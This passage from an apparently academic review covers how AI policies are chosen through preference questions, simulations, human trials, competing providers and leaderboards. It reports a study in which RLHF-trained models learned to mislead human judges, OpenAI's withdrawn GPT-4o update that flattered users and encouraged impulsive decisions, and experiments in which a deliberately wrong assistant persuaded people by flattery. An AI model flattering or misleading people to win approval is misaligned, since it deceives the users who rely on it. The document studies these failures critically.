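The original theorem covers one user, or many users who share a utility function. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues allow users to have different utility functions. They assume that each provider's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility is close to a non-negative combination of the providers' parts for that user.

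If providers can offer each user a personalised model, every user gets close to the benchmark in every equilibrium. The earlier proof applies to each user separately, because changing one user's model does not affect anyone else. Only some of the providers have to satisfy the assumption.

The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer the same model to everyone. Suppose two users each try to guess a hidden number between 1 and 100. They score 1 for a right answer, 0.05 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If neither model reveals anything, both users decline and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the number would tell both users and get only 1/3. So neither provider reveals it, and each user gets 0.05 instead of 1.

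Stronger assumptions restore the guarantee for shared models. One version requires each relevant provider's utility to be close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities. It also requires each of these providers to have a model that is best for all users at once, such as one that reveals everything the provider knows.

Even then, a newcomer can undo the guarantee for existing users. In another example, a provider fully informs its only user, who gets a utility of 1. A second user arrives with the same preferences, but the provider wants to keep the second user uninformed. If both must use the same model, the provider reveals nothing, and the first user's utility drops to 2/3. With personalised models, new arrivals do not weaken the guarantee.

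## Simulations with artificial users

The proofs bound the worst case, often loosely. To see how the methods usually perform, researchers replace the principal with a program. They choose the program's utility function, so they can calculate exactly the error in an estimate of the weights, or how much utility a choice loses.

### Learning the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues compared six ways of choosing comparison queries before trying one on people. Each artificial user had a linear utility over six objectives, with weights drawn at random. For each target accuracy ε, the researchers tested every method on the same 20 users, allowing it up to 250 queries per user.

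Random questions never reached the target. Sieving needed more than 100 questions at the stricter targets, and cutting planes needed up to about 50. The hybrid of the two needed fewer than either and almost as few as binary search on the weights. It also beat minimax regret, although minimax regret is designed to find one near-best candidate rather than to learn the weights.

The researchers then fixed ε at 0.05 and made the users unreliable. Before each answer, the program added a random amount between −δ and δ to one option's utility, so the simulated user sometimes picked the worse option, but only when the two utilities were within δ of each other. This noise affected binary search most. With δ at 0.1, cutting planes and the hybrid kept the error in the weights below 0.35. The hybrid's error under noise was 30% lower than binary search's.

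This error is the distance between the true and estimated weights after scaling both to length 1, and the utility lost because of it depends on the candidates. With two objectives, an error of 0.35 is the difference between w = 0.5 and w = 0.68. Suppose only policies A and C are available and the true w is 0.68. A chooser who estimates w at just under 0.5 picks C, which is worth 0.42 to this principal, instead of A, which is worth 0.68. With an error of 0.05, the same kind of mistake loses only about 0.035 in utility. So the hybrid is more robust than binary search, but heavy noise can still lead it to a poor choice.

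The noise is also mild in one respect, because the artificial user never misreads a question or picks a much worse option.

### Recommending from a fixed list

Vayanos and colleagues measured the quality of the final recommendation instead of the accuracy of the weights. They randomly generated lists of options and simulated 50 users for each list, some of whom answered inconsistently. On their scale, 0 is the utility that a chooser can guarantee without asking any questions, and 1 is the utility it could guarantee with full knowledge of the user's utility function.

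The table shows results after ten questions, each chosen based on earlier answers. "True rank" is the recommended option's position in the user's own ranking, where 1 is best. The ellipsoidal method updates probabilities over the weights after each answer, and the polyhedral method is designed to shrink the set of possible weights as fast as possible.

| Method | Guaranteed utility, worst user | Guaranteed utility, average | True rank, worst user | True rank, average |
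|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin questions | 0.91 | 0.94 | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.50 | 0.73 | 19.4 | 4.0 |
| Random questions | 0.54 | 0.70 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Polyhedral | 0.25 | 0.64 | 28.4 | 6.7 |

The maximin method does much better on guaranteed utility, which is the quantity it maximises, but its advantage is much smaller on what users actually got. The ellipsoidal method's recommendations ranked slightly higher on average, while the maximin method did better for the worst-served user. A chooser who can tolerate a few bad results therefore has little reason to prefer maximin questions, but an agency that must justify its choice to every principal has good reason to prefer them.

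Most of the benefit came from the first few questions. The worst user's guaranteed utility was 0.62 after one question and 0.87 after five. Fixing all ten questions in advance lowered the guarantee to 0.78, compared with 0.56 for ten random questions. Fixing them in advance also took more than two hours of computing, whereas choosing one question at a time took less than a second per question.

The regret version gave similar results. Averaged over questionnaires of different lengths, the worst-off user's normalised maximum regret was 0.38 with adaptive questions, 0.58 with the ellipsoidal method and 0.77 with random questions. The paper says that its offline version, which fixes the questions in advance, halves the worst-case regret, but its own figures show that the adaptive version does this, while the offline version reduces it from 0.66 to 0.51.

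Matching the questions to the decision rule made a modest difference. Questions designed for maximin gave a guaranteed utility of 0.84 and a maximum regret of 0.58, compared with 0.75 and 0.53 for questions designed for minimax regret.

Random lists may not resemble real policies, whose scores tend to rise and fall together, so Vayanos and colleagues added a case study on housing in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people were homeless there on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. They used historical records to construct alternative allocation policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and interpretability. This makes the trade-offs more realistic, but the outcome vectors are now predictions about untried policies.

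### Short menus of language models

Kim and colleagues tested their menu-building algorithm, PALM, on four tasks. Each artificial user is a weighting of reward models. A menu's loss is the share of the best achievable value that the worst-served user gives up. To find the best achievable value, they trained a separate policy for each test weighting with the same method they used for the menu.

They used three ways of producing a policy:

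- **Full fine-tuning** changes all the parameters of a model, here Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion. The task was school mathematics, with one reward for helpfulness and one for brevity. Wrong answers earned nothing for brevity.
- **Low-rank fine-tuning** trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone. The researchers applied it to the same model with prompts from a dataset called HelpSteer. They used four of a reward model's 19 scores: coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score called Prometheus.
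- **Decoding-time alignment** needs no new training. It takes models already trained for one objective each and blends their predictions word by word. The researchers used versions of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and safety, and versions of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

The table gives the largest loss for the smallest and largest menus in each task. The two baselines are menus of the same size, one built from evenly spaced weights and the other from random weights.

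| Task | Policies on the menu | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| HelpSteer (low-rank) | 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness and safety (decoding) | 1 | 44.5% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| | 4 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Three objectives (decoding) | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 34.9% |
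| | 6 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 26.3% |

The number of policies a menu needs depends on how sharply the objectives conflict. One policy was nearly enough for mathematics, where a short correct answer can also be helpful. For helpfulness and safety, the best single policy lost 44.5%, but two policies cut the loss to about 5%.

PALM did not always do best. With two policies for helpfulness and safety, evenly spaced weights did as well as PALM by this measure. When the researchers measured loss in absolute units, a baseline beat PALM in three cases, all with menus of one to three policies. This is not surprising, because they had selected PALM's menus for a low percentage loss.

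The comparison also favours PALM because PALM trains more policies than it keeps, while each baseline trains only the policies on its menu. For the five-policy HelpSteer menu, PALM trained 11 or 12 policies, far fewer than the 14,911 weightings on its grid but more than twice the baseline's five. A fairer test gives an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning steps, with a similar amount of training. In mathematics, with two training runs, this version lost 10.3%, 4.4% and 3.3% for menus of one, two and three policies, against PALM's 7.6%, 2.1% and 2.2%. For helpfulness and safety with three or four policies, the two were practically equal. PALM's special grid therefore helps in some tasks, but a developer could get much of the benefit by using search and pruning with an evenly spaced grid.

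The other advantage is that the "evenly spaced" baseline is partly random when there are three or more objectives. For a menu of five policies and three objectives, it used five weightings drawn at random from six evenly spaced ones. The baseline's loss rose from 4.5% with four policies to 13.7% with five, probably because the draw left out an important weighting that a sensible developer would have included.

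Kim and colleagues also tested the HelpSteer menus on users who could care about any of the 19 scores. PALM's loss rose only from 17.6% to 20.6% with two policies, and from 14.2% to 16.7% with three. But half of the 100 test users still cared only about the original four scores, and most of the others had weights drawn uniformly at random from all possible weightings. The largest of 19 weights drawn this way averages about 0.19, so these users want similar blends of all the scores and are easier to satisfy together. A user who cared only about one of the 15 omitted scores would be a harder test.

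### Mixtures of models

The equilibrium theorem for competing providers assumes that some weighted average of their utilities is close to the user's. Collina and colleagues looked for such averages among language models.

The first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from a dataset called ETHICS. The artificial user was GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge each action as an everyday person relying on gut feeling and to score it from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 then rephrased this instruction in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version. These variants served as the providers. The second test used film ratings from MovieLens. The average human rating of each film represented the user, and the providers were 100 versions of an instruction to rate films as an average viewer.

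The researchers fitted non-negative weights on part of the data and measured the mean squared error on the rest. With weights that summed to 1, the best mixture's error was about 52% lower than the best single variant's for ETHICS and 71% lower for MovieLens. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was therefore about 31% and 46% lower. When the weights could sum to any amount, the reduction in mean squared error stayed the same for ETHICS and rose to 75% for MovieLens. These mixtures gave weight to only about 18 variants for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

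A simple average of all the variants did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single variant. This bears on the argument that developers' failed attempts at alignment will cancel out. If 100 variants had independent errors averaging zero, their simple average would have about 1% of a typical variant's squared error. But prompt variants of one model share whatever that model gets wrong about films or morals, so they are not independent providers. Collina and colleagues found similar results with more varied instructions, such as judging as a utilitarian or a legal analyst, or rating films as a fan of one genre. These variants also differ only in their prompts, not in their training data or their developers' aims.

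The third test, which is more realistic, used OpinionQA, a dataset of individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each survey, a non-negative mixture of models fitted a person's answers better than the best single model. Some of that improvement may come from hedging. For each question, the dataset records one answer per person but a probability distribution per model, and squared error penalizes a confident wrong answer more than an even spread. A mixture can therefore score better without giving the person's answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

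All three tests measure average error, but the theorem's assumption covers every action and every state of the facts. As with reward models, the average error can be small even when the error in a rare case is large, so the results support the assumption mainly for typical cases.

### Small simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also simulated the best-AI selection game with up to six providers. Every provider knew all the relevant facts, and the user knew none. Each provider began with the model it would offer as a monopolist. The rejected providers then took turns switching to models that would win over the user and raise their own utility, until the market reached an equilibrium. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

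One invented market shows how a second provider helps the user. Three situations are possible, each with a different right action. The user gets 0.92 from the right action, 0.78 from a safe compromise and 0.10 from anything else. One provider always prefers the compromise, so without a competitor it always recommends it and the user gets 0.78. Another provider prefers the right action in the first situation and the compromise in the other two. If the situations are equally likely, its model gives the user about 0.83, so the user chooses it. The first provider could win the user back only by recommending the right action more often, which would leave it worse off than losing the user.

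In the simulations, adding a second provider usually brought a large improvement. The simulated game satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, so the user's utility could not fall below the theorem's guarantee, and it was usually higher. In some markets the worst equilibrium exactly matched the guarantee, so no higher guarantee can be proved in general.

In the market based on MovieLens, the user has very little to lose. The providers represent fans of six genres, and the user is again the average viewer. If each provider recommended its favourite of the three films listed for each genre, the user would never lose more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Good results in this market are therefore weak evidence about markets in which providers' interests seriously conflict with the user's.

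### Users who fit the method too well

The artificial users in the tests by Zilberstein and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues all had linear utilities, as the methods assume, so the tests don't show what happens when that assumption is wrong. The earlier principal who insists on at least 0.4 for both helpfulness and caution prefers B to A and B to C, exactly as a linear user with w = 1/2 would, so these preferences give no sign that the chooser's estimate is wrong. If a developer then adds a policy that scores 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.3 on caution, the chooser calculates its utility as 0.625, against 0.60 for B, and picks it, although the principal would reject it for scoring below 0.4 on caution.

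A reward model can be an equally misleading stand-in for a person. Kim and colleagues asked several of their helpfulness-and-safety policies whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with all its weight on safety answered that it is not wrong, though it advised avoiding unnecessary suffering. A policy with about 70% of its weight on helpfulness answered that most people consider it wrong. Many people who care about safety would probably prefer the second answer, but the simulation treats the first policy as the best one for a user who cares only about safety, because it uses the safety reward model as that user's utility function.

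## Trials with human participants

Unlike artificial users, people may lose patience, answer carelessly or care about something that no weighted sum can represent. Two trials have tested comparison queries on people judging policies for allocating scarce medical resources. Other researchers have let people choose between language models or measured how easily an assistant can talk people into a wrong answer.

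### Hospital beds during the pandemic

Johnston and colleagues tested Vayanos and colleagues' maximin questions on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to imagine helping a hospital in May 2020 decide which COVID-19 patients should get scarce critical care beds.

The candidate set contained 25 policies. Each was a small, randomly generated decision tree that scored patients by age and waiting time, then gave available beds to the highest scorers. A simulation based on UK data predicted 16 features of each policy. These were life years saved, the overall survival rate, the survival rate and the chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups, and two measures of inequality between the groups. Participants saw only the first 14, because the inequality measures were hard to interpret, but the method used all 16.

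Each participant answered ten questions selected by the maximin method and ten random ones. The order of the two sets varied across participants, and three short puzzles separated the sets to clear participants' memory. Each set of answers then yielded a maximin recommendation, and participants finished by choosing between the two recommended policies.

Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people and kept 193, after removing repeat attempts, nonsensical answers and implausibly fast responses. The guaranteed utility of the recommendation averaged 0.60 after the maximin questions and 0.52 after the random ones. The method calculates this guarantee from its own linear model, so the difference doesn't show that people got what they wanted.

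The participants' final choice is better evidence. Among the 155 with a strict preference, 33 more chose the recommendation from the maximin questions than the alternative. This implies a split of 94 to 61, or 61% for the maximin recommendation, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 68%. The other 38 participants were indifferent, some because both sets of answers had led to the same policy.

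The maximin questions helped, but about two in five participants with a preference favored the recommendation from the random questions. The trial doesn't show how good either recommendation was, because nobody ranked all 25 policies or compared the recommendations with the policy the method would have picked without asking any questions.

Of the 193 participants, 128 gave a unique sequence of answers to the maximin questions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that preferences differ enough to make individual questioning worthwhile. But careless clicking would produce the same variety, and the whole questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average. Even if the puzzles took no time, that leaves under 19 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 figures each. The answers can't have been pure noise, since the final choice would then have split evenly, but they were probably noisier than a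 hospital's would be. The participants were mostly young, white and male, although about half said they worked in healthcare.

### Weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used their hybrid algorithm to learn people's weights on the six objectives of heart allocation. In each question, participants chose between two hypothetical sets of results for the whole system or answered "too close to call". For example, one option might gain 9.7 life years per donor heart, while the other gained 10.4 but gave fewer transplants to disadvantaged patients.

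Twenty-six people finished. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, 39.8 on average, before the algorithm reached its target accuracy of 0.05. Each then answered ten more random questions, which the researchers used to test the learned weights.

Another 22 people, 46% of everyone who started, gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the study leaves them out. Excluding them does little harm if they quit because they were busy. But someone who finds it impossible to trade deaths on the waiting list against fairness would also be likely to quit, and a utility function would describe that person badly. The results may therefore make people look more like utility maximisers than they are.

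The 26 participants who finished came from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The published demographics don't show whether any were patients or transplant doctors. The study shows that highly educated volunteers can answer about 40 such questions, but their weights are a poor guide to what the public or the transplant community wants.

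### Do linear weights fit people?

The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers exactly, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the model's value for the chosen option is at most 0.1 below its value for the rejected one. Participants therefore picked an option whose modelled value was more than 0.1 lower only about 9% of the time. These errors matter most to a chooser who wants a near-best policy. The 91.2% doesn't measure how well the model predicts, because either choice counts as correct when the two values differ by less than 0.1.

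Some of the errors may come from people whose utility isn't linear, and others from people who answer inconsistently. The study can't separate the two because participants answered each question only once.

Zilberstein and colleagues also looked for nonlinear preferences by giving language models each participant's earlier answers and written explanations. A language model could in principle notice a hard limit or a strict priority that no set of weights can express. For the 13 participants who had written explanations, the results were:

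| Predictor | Test answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Linear weights | 82.3% |
| Best language model, given the linear weights as a hint | 79.2% |
| Best language model without the hint | 73.1% |

The top two predictors got 107 and 103 of the 130 test answers right, a difference too small to rank them. Still, neither the explanations nor the freedom to use other patterns improved the language models' predictions. This is only weak evidence for linear utility, because language models may be bad at weighing six numbers. A fairer test would compare linear utility with a statistical model that allows a minimum acceptable level for each objective.

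The other 13 participants, who wrote no explanations, were harder to predict, with about 69% accuracy. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that those who wrote explanations were more engaged. If so, linear weights fit more engaged people better, and would probably have fitted the 22 dropouts worst.

### What the transplant policy gained

To train a single policy, the researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights. The average weight was 0.37 for life years per heart, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and no more than 0.12 for any of the other four objectives. The weights differed a lot between individuals. For example, the weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

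The policy learned from records for January to March 2019 by imitating the allocations that would have been best in hindsight. The researchers then ran it on a simulation of the following nine months. The table also shows how much of the gap between the current rules and the hindsight optimum each policy closes, a measure the study doesn't report.

| Policy | Life years per heart | Utility | Share of hindsight optimum | Share of gap closed |
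|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | 4.53 | 0.308 | 66% | 0% |
| Greedy (most life years for each heart) | 10.21 | 0.430 | 92% | 77% |
| Trained on the averaged weights | 10.10 | 0.441 | 95% | 84% |
| Hindsight optimum | 10.06 | 0.466 | 100% | 100% |

The headline comparison of 95% with 66% is weak evidence about the value of asking people. The trained policy beats the current rules on every objective except the distance that hearts travel, so almost any weights would favour it. The greedy policy, which uses no one's answers, already reaches 92%. These percentages also depend on where zero lies on the utility scale. The share of the gap closed, shown in the last column, does not, and learning the weights raised it from 77% to 84%.

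The gain is real but modest, and most of it comes from better access for disadvantaged patients. It would probably hold under different weights. Compared with the greedy policy, the trained policy scores about 0.006 lower on life years and 0.09 higher on access for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, on the study's scales. On those two objectives alone, a participant would prefer the trained policy even if they gave life years ten times as much weight as access.

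These gains are simulated. The 26 participants were never asked whether they preferred the trained policy to the greedy one, and asking that question is what makes the hospital-bed trial persuasive.

### Choosing between language models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which people used the candidate policies themselves. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had all taken part in a study of language models two years earlier. People in that study had given about 46 ratings each on average. The researchers used the ratings to tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a short numerical code for each person, which adjusted its responses to that person's tastes.

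Each participant talked to four models about each of four topics, without knowing which model was which. Two of the models were the original Llama and a version of it whose instructions described the participant.

| Model | Preferred on first response | Average rating relative to the original, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
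| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Tuning on other people's preferences brought most of the benefit. Individual tuning added only about 1.5 points, and after full conversations the two tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. For everyday conversation, a developer might lose little by offering everyone the same well-tuned policy. Kirk and colleagues caution that the pooled model may have suited these participants unusually well, because its training data included their ratings and they may have returned to similar topics. The described-person version did poorly in large part because its responses were shorter, and larger models might use such descriptions better.

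A smaller trial found a larger effect with fewer responses from participants. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) asked 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. They treated each volunteer's reward function as a weighted sum of base reward functions, which they had learned from simulated users. They estimated the weights from the first 15 choices. For the last 15 prompts, one answer was the default from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's weights. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

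This is indirect evidence that linear weights are useful after 15 comparisons. It doesn't show that the weights had to be personal, because the trial had no version adapted to the average volunteer. The results of Kirk and colleagues suggest that such a version could have won nearly as often.

### How consistent are people's answers?

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to both rate and rank the four models. The highest-rated model came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time. The model participants wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only about 30–39% of cases, when chance would give 25%. The consistency of a person's own answers limits how well any method can predict their choices, so some of the errors in the heart-transplant study are probably unavoidable.

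Broader preferences seem more stable. When participants saw a description they had written two years earlier of how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

GPT-4o also played the part of each participant. As a group, these simulated users came close to the human ranking of the four models. But they identified the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time when they read that person's real conversations, and 32.3% when they conducted their own conversations. In the latter case, they ranked the first model listed as best 44.9% of the time, and the last only 7.2%. A developer could use simulated users to compare models for a whole population, with the order of the models shuffled, but they are a poor substitute for questioning a particular principal.

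An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) raises doubt about whether people have settled preferences between AI responses. Fifty online annotators compared pairs of responses and then explained each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Annotators noticed only 9% of these swaps, and many wrote a justification for the response they had rejected. One annotator praised a swapped response as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

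Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering instead of reporting stable ones. The result is a reason to distrust the explanations people give afterwards, but it is weaker evidence against the choices themselves. Annotators saw the swapped response without the other one beside it, so many may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. They missed 91% of swaps, but this doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since a normal annotation system records the choice before anyone explains it. Asking people to make the same comparison again a week later would test stability more directly.

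Wu's other experiments show why unstable answers would matter. Swapping 10% of the labels in a training set lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. With half the labels swapped, best-of-N selection did no better than picking at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising with N.

### When people prefer the worse answer

Even consistent preferences can favour the wrong things. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, every additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The tuned models also flattered and agreed with participants more, and each extra point of this sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher, after allowing for length. A person may enjoy flattery, so this doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, which is easier to test with questions that have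 a correct answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people are predicted to rate highly. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made the models' answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long story and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

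Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

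Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often can't read everything either. That is true of many real judges, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the story. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the settings and did not repeat the human judgements, and they accept that rewarding a model for winning approval can teach it to mislead. The original experiment is best read as showing what happens when a model can't find the right answer and is rewarded for sounding right, and it is poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

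More recent experiments tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants two-choice questions on physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far participants still relied on it.

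| | Persuaded by an assistant with a record of being right | Persuaded by an assistant with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers soon stopped trusting the bad assistant. Without that feedback, they didn't distinguish between the two assistants. The bad assistant's apparent advantage in the second row is not reliable. Jones and colleagues picked hard questions, on which an earlier group of students scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. People might resist bad advice better on subjects they know. The experiments hint at this, since arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when participants were already confident in their answer.

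Flattering the participant was the tactic most strongly associated with success. In an experiment with feedback, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

The results with and without feedback suggest that a trial period protects users of competing models only if the users learn which advice was right. With medical or financial advice, they may not find out for years, so someone else would have to check a sample of the answers during the trial.

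## Records of how deployed systems were chosen

Records of real choices can reveal failures that the proofs assume away, such as a provider swapping models or a test that leaves out what matters most. They rarely let us measure regret, because nobody knows the true utility function of the users or patients affected, and the rejected candidates are usually never deployed.

### An update that users liked

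In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much reliance on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company decided to release the update.

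Most of the evidence favoured release. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like the new version. Tests on fixed sets of prompts also looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to release the update based on the users' ratings.

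The user test was a weak check because it shared a flaw with the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and also do well in a test that counts the ratings. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

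The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Some of the proofs about comparisons assume that a policy's utility is the sum of its components' utilities, so testing each component separately is enough. When components interact, the chooser has to test the combination. OpenAI tested the combined update, but not for sycophancy.

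OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try models early. It planned to offer several default personalities as well, since one could not suit 500 million weekly users. Users would choose from a short menu, but those who enjoy flattery could still pick a flattering personality. Both accounts were written within days of the withdrawal, so they record what OpenAI intended but not how it decided later releases.

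Giving expert testers a veto would probably have stopped this update. Whether a veto is a good general rule depends on how often testers object to models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figures for that. It also gives no estimate of how much better the previous version was, or for how many users.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a single number. On Arena's scale, a model with score R₁ beats one with score R₂ with probability

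1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Arena fits the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to beat it 64% of the time. Unlike a simple win rate, the score accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. The scores also predict results between models that never met. If one model leads a second by 100 points and the second leads a third by 100, the first should beat the third 76% of the time.

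A single score for each policy cannot show that voters want different things. Suppose policies A, B and C are on the leaderboard, half the voters have w = 0.9 and the other half have w = 0.1. If everyone votes for the policy that gives them more utility, every pair splits the vote evenly and all three policies get the same score. But the first group gets 0.83 from A and 0.27 from C, while the second group gets the reverse. A voter who takes the tie to mean that the policies are equally good could lose 0.56 in utility.

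### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues examined about two million contests on Arena and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

The highest of several noisy scores overstates quality on average, even if all the variants are identical. Suppose a company submits copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. One copy scores 1,200 on average. The higher of two scores is 1,210 three times out of four and 1,190 otherwise, which averages 1,205. The highest of five averages about 1,209. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores is about 20 points too high on average.

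Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. In a reply published by Arena, the operators correctly point out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. Such noise can therefore move a model several places.

The size of the bias is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for their simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena says the larger figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores vary, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. With evenly matched opponents whose scores are known, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, so the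 best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high.

Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then appear to be about 45 points better than the average variant. About 36 of those points are real, and the other 9 are luck, which disappears as new votes replace the old ones. Arena argues that the real part is a benefit because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

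This argument holds only if votes measure what users want and the company releases the model that people voted on, and neither is guaranteed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. A customer who downloaded Llama 4 because of the original ranking would have received a different policy from the one ranked. The theorem about competing providers does not cover this case because it assumes that each provider commits to the model the user evaluates.

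Companies can also train on data from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's, but this may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for a particular test, but it doesn't establish how much such training would raise a model's position on the leaderboard.

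Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories, but Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to any provider.

### Arena's current rules

As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let companies test several variants anonymously, and Arena shares the results with them privately. If a company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this practice to September 2025. Singh and colleagues had also called for a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and for publication of every score, but the rules include neither.

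The preliminary label addresses luck, but the rules don't specify whether votes from before the release still count. If they do, about half of the bias remains when a model has as many new votes as old ones. New votes also cannot correct for voters who prefer flattery.

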